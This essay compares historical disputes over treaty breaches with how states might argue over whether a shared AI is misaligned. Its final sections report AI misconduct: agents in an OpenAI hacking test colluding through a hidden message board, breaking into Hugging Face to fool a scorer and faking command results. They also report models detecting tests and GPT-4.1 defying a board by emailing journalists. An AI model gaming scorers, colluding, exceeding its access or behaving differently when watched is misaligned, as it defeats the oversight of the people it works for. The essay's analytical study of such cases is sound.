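The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having any ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019) says that Russia had come to resent a ban that left other countries free to build such missiles. In 2007, with American approval, Russia tried to persuade other states to join the treaty or to scrap their missiles on the same terms. When that failed, Anderson and Nelson write, it decided to cheat. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729.

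The United States gave Russia a good deal of evidence but told the public very little. Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, quotes the State Department's list of the evidence it gave Russia, which included Russia's internal name for the launcher vehicle, the companies that built the system, the coordinates of the tests and an account of Russian efforts to disguise them. Officials told Ryan that they withheld the details from everyone else to protect their sources. The American government did not name the missile in public until late 2017. A year later the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, described how he believed Russia had concealed the violation. Russia had first fired the missile to a long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It had then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, but only to a range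 below 500 kilometres.

Russia denied the allegations and made its own. It said that the United States had broken the treaty with its target rockets, its armed drones and its missile-defence launchers in Romania, which are a land version of a ship's launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the land launchers could not fire Tomahawks without changes, including new software. Ryan, a retired American general, wrote that if the press reports were accurate, Russia had "definitely violated" the treaty, but the United States might have come so close to doing so "that the difference is negligible".

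The treaty's forum, the Special Verification Commission, had last met in 2003. The United States called a session in 2016 and again presented its evidence. The commission could discuss a charge but had no power to rule on it, and neither side changed its position. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers declared that they too had concluded that the missile violated the treaty. They were allies of the United States, but they also had more to lose than anyone if the treaty ended, because it kept such missiles out of Europe. The next month Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher in Moscow and said that the missile's range was 480 kilometres. American and other NATO officials stayed away, arguing that seeing the canister would not show how far the missile could fly.

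American officials had other reasons to dislike the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that it would ban over 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles if China were a party. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he meant to leave, he cited China as well as Russia. Congress had already authorised $58 million in late 2017 for research on a mobile ground-launched missile with a range of up to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty banned testing and possessing such missiles but not researching them, so the programme probably complied with its wording, though Russia's ambassador called it a first step towards a violation.

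The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the US military fired a Tomahawk from a launcher on an island off California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia took the test as proof of its old complaint about the US launchers in Romania, which were of the same family. The Pentagon said the two systems had different configurations.

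Evidence for the original charge has grown since then. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one had travelled more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is a party to the war and has reasons to publicise this. But if the figure is even roughly right, the missile's range was well over twice what Russia had claimed.

The allegation was therefore probably true, and it was also convenient for the United States. The official US position was that it would have stayed in the treaty if Russia had scrapped the missile in 2018, but its interest in matching China suggests that it would have looked for another way out before long. Russia's leaders had also hinted at leaving ever since the United States quit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and as late as 2017 Putin was describing the INF Treaty as one-sided disarmament.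 By violating the treaty secretly, Russia got the missile and left the United States to end the treaty and take part of the blame.

### Open Skies and New START

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In May 2020 the United States gave notice that it would leave, citing Russian violations. Graef (2020), in *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance*, compared the State Department's annual reports on compliance. In the public versions from 2005 to 2017, the department said that Russia had failed to meet its obligations, or expressed serious concerns, but never formally found it "in violation". It first did so in the 2018 report, which was also the first prepared entirely under the Trump administration. Two of the main disputes were already years old by then. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its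 enclave on the Baltic, since 2014, and Graef thinks the treaty gave it no basis for doing so. It also kept flights 10 kilometres away from the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, which it alone among the members recognised as states. A newer charge was that Russia used the photographs to pick targets in America. Graef finds this far-fetched, because the treaty's cap on camera resolution had not changed since 2002. The new wording may have been preparation for an exit, or officials may have lost patience with real violations. In February 2020 Russia allowed one flight that slightly exceeded its Kaliningrad limit, and Graef could not tell whether it did so to improve its public case or as a sign of goodwill.

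Russia suspended New START in February 2023, three weeks after the United States formally accused it of non-compliance. Russia had refused to readmit American inspectors, whose visits both sides had paused during the pandemic, and had put off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. It complained that sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling, that the United States had converted some bombers and submarine launchers in ways that nobody could verify, and that the United States was helping Ukraine attack bases for Russia's long-range bombers. The treaty let a party withdraw on three months' notice but said nothing about suspension. Russia promised to respect the limits on warheads and launchers until the treaty expired in February 2026, so the suspension mainly freed it from inspection during a war without its having to announce a withdrawal.

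### Three possible signs of a pretext

In hindsight, three kinds of conduct seem to identify the states that used a claim of breach as a pretext: preparing to leave before making the claim, refusing a forum that could have judged it, and deploying forbidden forces soon after leaving.

| Case | Preparation | Forum | After the break | The allegation in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locarno, 1936 | Marching orders five days before | Germany refused the Court | Troops moved the same day | No other party accepted it, and Hitler used it as an occasion |
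| Agreed Framework, 2002–03 | No known US military preparation | None could rule; North Korea refused an IAEA inquiry | North Korea's reactor ran within three months | Broadly true, with a doubtful timetable |
| Iran deal, 2018 | US sanctions powers already in place | The US did not use it | First sanctions back in three months | No serious breach of the deal, but real concealment earlier |
| INF, 2014–19 | US research money, three years after the charge | The US used it, but it could not rule | US test after 16 days | Probably true |
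| Open Skies, 2020 | Harsher US reports from 2018 | Both sides had used it for years | Nothing to deploy | Partly sound |
| New START, 2023 | None known | Russia put off a meeting | Russia promised to keep the limits | Unresolved |

In the German case, evidence of earlier preparation suggests that the alleged breach was a pretext, but the documents are ambiguous. At the Nuremberg trial, the prosecution produced a secret order for Operation Schulung ("training"), dated 2 May 1935, the day France and the Soviet Union signed their pact. According to PHDN (1945), a history site that reproduces the transcript, the prosecution argued that Germany had already planned the occupation of the Rhineland by then, but conceded in another passage that the order never mentions it. The final orders of 2 March 1936 do mention the Rhineland and give the Franco-Soviet pact as the reason, even though they were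 top secret and meant only for the armed forces. A government may repeat its pretext in its own files, so finding the official reason there does not prove that it was sincere.

In the INF case, the Americans had made their charge three years before the $58 million, and a state that truly believes its rival is cheating has good reason to start catching up. An observer who knew only of the money might have made the opposite error and concluded that they had invented the charge in order to build missiles. Preparation that comes before any complaint is more suspicious than preparation that follows one, but the order of events is still weak evidence, because armed forces plan for many things that their governments never do, and a government may suspect a breach long before it says so.

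Under a settlement with a fallback clause, the other parties could infer even less from preparation, because every state that relied on the clause would have kept a reserve with the others' consent. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 531 of the 1,531 alarms, or about 35 per cent, came from sincere claimants. Suppose that every opportunist and four out of five sincere claimants make preparations that a rival can detect. Of the 1,425 claimants who had prepared, 425 would be sincere, or about 30 per cent, so finding the preparations would barely change the rival's estimate. Work beyond what the clause allowed, such as training a new model in secret, should be much stronger evidence of opportunism.

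In these cases, refusing to take the dispute to a court or commission was a better sign of a weak claim of breach. Both accusers had weak claims and avoided bodies that might have rejected them. Germany rejected its opponent's offer to go to court, made both before and after the troops moved, although the dispute was over a question of law that a court could have answered from published texts. The United States bypassed the Iran deal's commission at a time when inspectors' reports went against its claim.

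But a state can have honest reasons for refusing. It may think the judges biased, as Schmitz thought the Council was, or fear that the harm will be done before they rule. That fear would be reasonable in a state that believed a misaligned AI was running much of its economy. A state also risks little by accepting a forum that can't decide anything. The United States lost nothing by going to the Special Verification Commission, and an opportunist could have done the same. Some of the refusals also came from the accused. North Korea turned away the IAEA's inquiry, and it very probably had something to hide. So before treating a refusal as a sign of a pretext, other governments would have to ask whether the forum was fair, quick enough, and able to rule against the state that stayed away.

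Fast deployment seems the most natural of the three signs, since a state that moves at once must have wanted the freedom to move. Germany's troops were marching before the other parties could have read its memorandum. The American missile test sixteen days after the INF Treaty lapsed suggests a government eager to be rid of the treaty, but the evidence is ambiguous. The test used an existing missile and an existing type of launcher, and Anderson and Nelson report that Russia already had several battalions of the 9M729 in the field. The United States did not send a launcher for missiles of this range abroad until 2024, when one went to the Philippines, and that five-year wait suggests it had no urgent use for its new freedom.

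Speed is also a poor guide to motive when the claimant has nothing to deploy. Leaving Open Skies gave the United States no new weapon, so the speed of deployment could not have revealed any ulterior motive it had. In the North Korean case, the accused state restarted forbidden equipment, and its reactor was running about eleven weeks after it announced that it would restart it. A state that sincerely feared a misaligned AI would restart its own systems as fast as it could, and so would an opportunist hoping to get ahead, though they might use those systems differently.

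An observer using all three signs together would have identified Germany's 1936 claim as a pretext, which it was by any standard. The same observer would have had some suspicion of the United States in the INF dispute, where the charge was probably true. The signs are evidence only about motive, and dismissing the American charge because of the research money and the quick test would have meant ignoring a real missile.

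The sample is also flawed because access to records is uneven. Germany's motives are unusually clear because it lost a war and its enemies captured its files, while the corresponding Russian records and many of the American ones are closed. The case that fits the signs best is therefore also the one investigators could examine most closely.

The other fault is that all of these agreements broke down or were close to it. Most treaty complaints probably don't end that way. Under Open Skies, Russia lifted its altitude limits over Chechnya in 2016, and in the same year the United States opened all its island territories to Russian flights after repeated requests. Even the Rhineland ban had minor disputes. In 1924 the Allied ambassadors' conference decided that the presence of German army musicians in the zone was a violation. Five years later Germany agreed to cut some railway lines there to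 a single track and to shorten or remove 13 loading ramps. Nobody left a treaty over any of these disputes. To judge how reliable the three signs are, one would need to know how often governments in such disputes drew up plans or avoided a forum but stayed in the agreement.

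## What happened when an alleged breach was hard to prove?

Four other disputes resemble a claim of misalignment more closely than Germany's complaint about a published pact did, because the parties argued about the facts for months or years. The charge about a Soviet radar proved true. The charges about a poison in South-East Asia and about Iraq's stockpiles were almost certainly false, and the charge about very small nuclear tests is still unresolved.

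### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's edge and face outwards, because a large radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The United States called it a gross violation. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) points out that the United States had announced its own missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, earlier in 1983. It therefore clearly stood to benefit from the charge.

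The dispute was over the radar's purpose, not its location or the direction it faced. A statement attached to the treaty exempted large radars built to track objects in space, and Soviet officials said that this was one of them. The Reagan administration suggested that it might belong to a nationwide missile defence. An internal CIA report of June 1986 concluded that it was an ordinary early-warning radar in the wrong place, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The radar would close a gap in the Soviet warning system, and the builders had put it near existing transport to save money. The CIA did not release the report until 2000. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms-control adviser, conceded in an internal note that the radar broke the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

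Experts on both sides therefore had the answer within about three years, but the public dispute went on for three more. In September 1987, three American congressmen toured the half-built radar and thought it was unlikely to be intended for directing interceptors. At talks in Geneva in August 1988, a Soviet official informally suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Americans insisted that the Soviets dismantle it and warned that they might declare it a material breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

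The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar was an "open violation". Moscow had already decided to dismantle it. *And in Moscow*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial of the time, observed that the radar had bolstered the argument that Soviet cheating compelled the United States to build missile defences, and that this rationale was now gone. An accuser can use a true charge for other purposes only until the accused corrects the violation. The treaty lasted another 12 years.

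### Yellow rain, 1981–87

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of using poison against Hmong villagers in Laos and Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia. Refugees had described hundreds of attacks, often by aircraft that released a yellow rain, and had handed in yellow-spotted leaves and stones. A University of Minnesota laboratory under contract to the US government reported that some samples contained trichothecenes, poisons that moulds make.

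No Western observer had seen an attack, and investigators could not go to the villages, so they questioned refugees in Thai camps. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that a US Army team's interpreters chose only refugees who said they had witnessed an attack, which left out anyone who might have contradicted them.

The samples could be taken abroad, though, and several governments tested them. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical-defence laboratory, examined one under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. Scientists in various countries eventually examined at least 100 yellow samples this way, and all were mostly pollen. American officials then proposed that the Soviet Union had mixed pollen into the poison to help it stay in the lungs, and one of them called it a "clever, clever mixture". But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian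 Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in the region and that no two spots had the same mix, even on one leaf, which would be unlikely if the mixture had been made in a factory.

Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied bees in Thailand, thought the spots were bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees near Chiang Mai leave their nests together and fly too high to see easily, dropping hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes. Chinese villagers had mistaken a similar shower for poison in 1976. A State Department official still dismissed the idea as "pure speculation", according to The Harvard Crimson.

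Bees could explain the rain but not the toxins, so the charge came to depend on the chemistry.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes reported |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine, plus some leaves and powders | In nearly 40 per cent of the blood and urine |
| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental | None |
| Porton Down | About 50 environmental, 20 from people | None |
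| Swedish defence institute | About 50 | None |

French government chemists found no toxins either, though a laboratory at Rutgers University reported some in a sample that ABC News had obtained. The Minnesota laboratory's highest reading, 143 parts per million of the toxin T-2, came from a sample in which neither the US Army nor Porton Down could find any. The Minnesota laboratory had handled the same toxins in bulk for years, so traces left on its equipment might have caused false positives. A later Army intelligence report listed 24 positive results among 146 people who had supposedly not been attacked.

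Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed before the other laboratories tested for them. But Meselson and Robinson note that pure T-2 is stable. An Army study did find that traces of T-2 in monkeys' blood were useful as evidence for only about six hours, and most of the alleged victims had given blood weeks after the supposed attacks.

A joint team from the State and Defense Departments checked the testimony in Thailand from 1983 to 1986. One man who said he had seen six deaths "with his own eyes" had heard about them from others. After two years the team reported that it could not conclude that poison had been used, but the government did not publish this. The government never withdrew the charge, and *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) says that the government's 1987 report on Soviet compliance still repeated it.

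Meselson and Robinson were leading critics of the charge, but most of the negative results came from the defence laboratories of the United States and friendly countries, which had no reason to protect the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was running a huge biological weapons programme at the time, in breach of the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The United States was right to suspect it of cheating on germ and toxin weapons, though the charge it publicised was almost certainly false.

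### Iraq, 2002–03

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors destroyed a great deal before they left in 1998, but Iraq's records did not account for everything it had made. Iraq might have hidden the rest or, as it claimed, destroyed it in 1991 without keeping proper records.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. Over the next three and a half months the main UN team, under Hans Blix, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of those missiles. It found no stockpiles. Blix told the Council that Iraq had still not explained what had happened to its old anthrax and nerve agent, but he warned against concluding that they still existed.

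In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons and was seeking aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The IAEA, which handled nuclear inspections, could examine the tubes and thought they were better suited to Iraq's rocket programme. It also found that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forged. The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from a defector in Germany, who later admitted he had made it up. It was harder to check because American intelligence officers could not question him freely.

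On 7 March Blix said that the remaining work would take months, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country until 2004 and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Troops later found thousands of old chemical shells and warheads, but these dated from before the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild once sanctions ended, and he had a reason to look guilty in the meantime, because he had let Iran believe that he might still be armed.

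A search that finds nothing may change few minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is 90 per cent sure that hidden weapons exist, and that three months of inspection would have a 70 per cent chance of finding them if they did. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be about 73 per cent sure. If they continue until their total chance of finding the weapons would have reached 95 per cent, and still find nothing, it should be only 31 per cent sure. The extra months that Blix asked for might therefore have mattered more than the ones he got, at least to a government whose decision depended on the result.

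### Very small nuclear tests, 2019–26

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but does not define one, as the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). The United States interprets the treaty as banning any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiators understood it that way, but Bromund (2019), in *Alleged Russian Violations of Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, calls this only the American interpretation. Lewis thinks Russia and China may believe the treaty allows very small reactions. If so, one state could sincerely accuse another of a banned test and the other could sincerely deny it.

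In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, but he backed off when a moderator pressed him (Breaking Defense, 2019). Two weeks later his agency stated without qualification that Russia had carried out tests with a nuclear yield, while raising only "questions" about China. In its 2020 report, the State Department kept the general charge but admitted that it did not know "how many, if any" such experiments Russia had conducted in 2019 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*). Russia denied any breach. The Biden administration repeated the finding in its first compliance report, so the charge cannot be put down solely to one administration's dislike of treaties.

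On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and days later he told an interviewer that Russia and China were testing in secret. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that weaker waves reach the surrounding rock. His colleague Christopher Yeaw then put the event at 09:18 GMT and magnitude 2.75, citing data from a seismic station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion.

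CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the treaty's sensors, confirmed two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so it could not say with confidence what had caused them. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge, because the waves fitted an explosion but an earthquake could look the same in records from a single station.

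Another possible explanation is a mine blast. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) searched three days of records from the region for waves that resembled those of earlier events and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Two thirds fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests working hours at open-pit mines. The alleged test falls in the same hours. Kitov does not rule out a hidden test, and an analyst still needs to review the events. Yeaw had dismissed mining as an explanation.

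The network would probably have missed the alleged test even if it happened. Liang cites a 2012 scientific review estimating that decoupling in hard rock, like that at China's test site, makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-tonne test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. Sensors can sometimes do better at known test sites, where analysts can compare new signals with records of old explosions. Still, the lack of a clear detection is weak evidence either way, although China's ambassador in Vienna cited it to dispute the charge (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026).

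Inspectors can't visit the site under the treaty until it is in force, and nine more states must ratify it first, including the United States and China.

American officials clearly used the claims to justify renewed testing. DiNanno raised them straight after mentioning Trump's announcement. When Yeaw was asked what "equal basis" meant, he told his audience to "look no further than China or Russia", according to TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*. China called the charge a pretext. The timing gives that reply some support, since the announcement came three months before the detailed accusation. The government's compliance report of April 2025 also had not mentioned the alleged Chinese test, as The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) notes. But a former official told CNN that the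 United States had declassified the information, so secrecy may explain why officials had not mentioned the test earlier.

On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that the experiment imitated decoupling in a cavity about 300 metres down, and that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests. The data may help settle the next dispute, but they cannot add to what one station recorded in 2020.

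### What a dispute over an AI's goals would have

The Krasnoyarsk radar stood in one place for six years and looked the same to every satellite, but a model is a file that its operators can copy, retrain or delete in far less time. The chemists who tested yellow rain often had different leaves, and they argued over whether the toxin had decayed. With a shared AI, every laboratory could test an identical copy and repeat the others' tests exactly. To show that a copy was genuine, the parties could record a cryptographic hash when they started the system. This is a short code computed from the file, and it would almost certainly change if even one digit of the file changed. If the AI went on learning, though, a copy from June might not reveal what it was pursuing in September. The parties would have to keep dated copies where the shared AI could not reach them, or the evidence might be lost.

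The radar was also easier to judge because the treaty's rule was mostly about position and direction. The dispute dragged on over the one exception that depended on purpose, and misalignment is itself a matter of purpose. Drafters could add rules about things inspectors can see, such as a ban on running the shared AI on unlisted machines. A claimant could then prove a breach without proving anything about the AI's goals. Such rules would catch a careless misaligned AI but not one like Consensus-1, which behaves well until it no longer needs to.

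Independent laboratories did most to discredit the yellow rain charge. Each party to a settlement could keep its own laboratory, but the results would be much weaker evidence if all the laboratories used the same methods. In the earlier example, honest testing missed a real fault 20 per cent of the time. Five laboratories making independent errors would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five sharing one flawed method would all miss it once in five. The laboratories might share a method unintentionally, especially if the parties had idled their own AI systems and asked the shared AI to help analyse the results.

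Even good negative results may not end the argument. Officials who believed in yellow rain treated the pollen as proof of Soviet cunning, and someone accusing a very capable AI can say it passed a test because it knew it was being tested. With an AI this may be true, so the other parties can't simply dismiss it. But a claimant who would explain away every result has stopped relying on evidence, and the other parties could ask the claimant before the test which result would change its mind.

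Access to the shared AI would probably be better than access was in Iraq or at the Chinese test site, since all the parties would have helped to build the system. But a state that receives a copy of the AI for testing could use it for its own purposes, whereas inspecting a radar does not give the inspector a working radar. The parties might therefore allow tests only at a site that they guard together, and a claimant that wanted more access could say that the others were hiding something.

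In a dispute over a shared AI, the scarcest resource would be time. The United States could wait six years over Krasnoyarsk because a half-built radar could not guide anything. A shared AI would be running throughout the inquiry, and if it were misaligned, it could use those months to make itself harder to stop. The United States had an army ready to invade Iraq and did not wait for the inspectors to finish. A state with a reserve of old chips would be under similar pressure to act before an inquiry ended. Switching off the shared AI during the inquiry would help, if the parties' economies could manage without it.

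The radar dispute also ended partly because people in Moscow had known the truth since at least 1986, and a new leadership found it useful to admit it. If one party had sabotaged the shared AI, somebody in that government might one day admit it too. But perhaps no human would know about a fault that arose by accident in training, in which case a new government could not admit to it.

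## What evidence could show that a shared AI is misaligned?

When nobody can or will confess to a fault, the parties have to look for it in the AI. They could examine any harmful acts it has committed, the reasoning it writes down as it works, its behaviour in tests, and the activity inside its network while it runs. Researchers have used all four kinds of evidence to study today's models, including a competitor's model in one case. However, the AI's defenders can offer an innocent explanation for each kind.

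### Harmful acts

Investigators would probably start with logs of the commands the AI ran, the messages it sent and the machines it used. If it repeatedly did something the parties had forbidden, they might infer that it was pursuing a goal they had not given it. Its defenders could answer that it had made an error or received bad instructions, or that the task itself was faulty. An AI that cuts off a city's electricity may be trying to weaken the country, or it may be working from an old map of the grid. The AI's acts are hard to deny if nobody has tampered with the logs, but this evidence may come too late to be useful, as it does with Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*.

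The best-documented real case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports on an inquiry that METR, a tester of AI systems, carried out with Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator access to a cluster of Hugging Face's servers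 and downloaded four private code repositories.

Nobody disputes that this happened, but people disagree about why. A faulty test is part of the explanation. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Confusion over instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some settings, and once they found the message board, they received assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as orders.

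These explanations account for the cheating better than for the attack. The instructions allowed only one route into the target, and METR found that agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat or give up, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents would break into an unrelated company. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

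### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can search this text for plans and motives. If a model writes down a plan to deceive somebody and then carries it out, investigators can reasonably infer that the deception was deliberate. But the text may leave out what caused the act, and a model may write down an idea and then reject it. The text can also be so compressed that people misread it.

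The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had unusually good access to such text. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the internal model that had powered about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They relied on OpenAI for the data, though they checked its coverage by tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts. They agreed the list of questions with OpenAI beforehand, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use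 of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. The agents had quickly learned to calculate any task's flag without doing the task, but after reading the published ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer to read their records and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags without spending days looking for ways to fool the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 per cent seemed mainly to want to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records.

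OpenAI, publishing on the same day, called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, though it agreed that many agents had kept going because of their reasoning about the scorer. Early press coverage in July was milder, with Fortune (2026) describing agents that were looking for answers and citing a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The difference would matter a great deal in a settlement, because looking up answers is ordinary cheating, whereas an AI that studies its scorer in order to fool it is close to what the parties would fear most. Two states could read the same transcripts and each choose the account that suited it.

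The investigators claimed little certainty about motives. They had far too much text for people to read, so AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the team had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation, and it often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The team never caught it lying but could not rule out that it had. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained command results that agents had faked, although every fake the team found was a small and obvious trial. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends on the same AI analysis, so it is weaker than the finding that they worked together, which the surviving messages show directly.

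The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A claimant would need to answer these questions to show that a shared AI was misaligned and had not just behaved badly once. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

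### Behaviour in tests

Testers put the AI in an invented situation and record what it does. If it lies or seizes control, they infer that it might do the same in real use. They can also repeat the test with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a real incident. Defenders of the AI usually argue that the test pushed it towards the bad act, or that an unreliable judge scored the result.

The nearest thing to rival states testing each other's AI is an exercise from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called it a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation". *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with two of Anthropic's own. In the largest test, one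 Claude model invented situations from 250 starting prompts and played them out with the model under test. Another Claude model then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. The misuse scores drew on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's, and found none of them "egregiously misaligned". Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with crimes such as planning attacks or making drugs. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. The favourable results for o3 are fairly persuasive because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor's model.

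Access was much narrower than in the Hugging Face inquiry. Each company used the other's ordinary developer service, with some safety filters relaxed, and Anthropic could not run tests that needed the models' private reasoning. Because Anthropic also knew its own models better, Bowman and colleagues put little weight on precise comparisons. The companies showed each other their results before publication to reduce misunderstandings. States in a dispute over a shared AI would need deeper access and would have stronger reasons to interpret the results uncharitably.

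One of the tests shows how much a result can depend on the tester. GPT-4.1 played the controller of a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. It changed the distribution, and when the board tried to change it back, GPT-4.1 emailed journalists. The AI running the test had told GPT-4.1 that it had full autonomy and had later shown it a list of press contacts, a step that Bowman and colleagues themselves call "somewhat gratuitous". A state that wanted to accuse the model could report the emails without mentioning the list, so that the test looked like a simple case of an AI in charge of public infrastructure defying its owners.

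### Why a clean test does not clear the AI

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than that developer's older ones. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

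Models recognise a test more easily when asked about it than unprompted, so researchers also count how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 per cent in one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7. The latest figures are from *SayDo* (2026), a November study of hazardous tasks involving robots. Where the reasoning was visible, it showed models suspecting a test in 19 per cent of episodes that needed a single answer, but in only 6 per cent of episodes where they controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that all such rates are minimums, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

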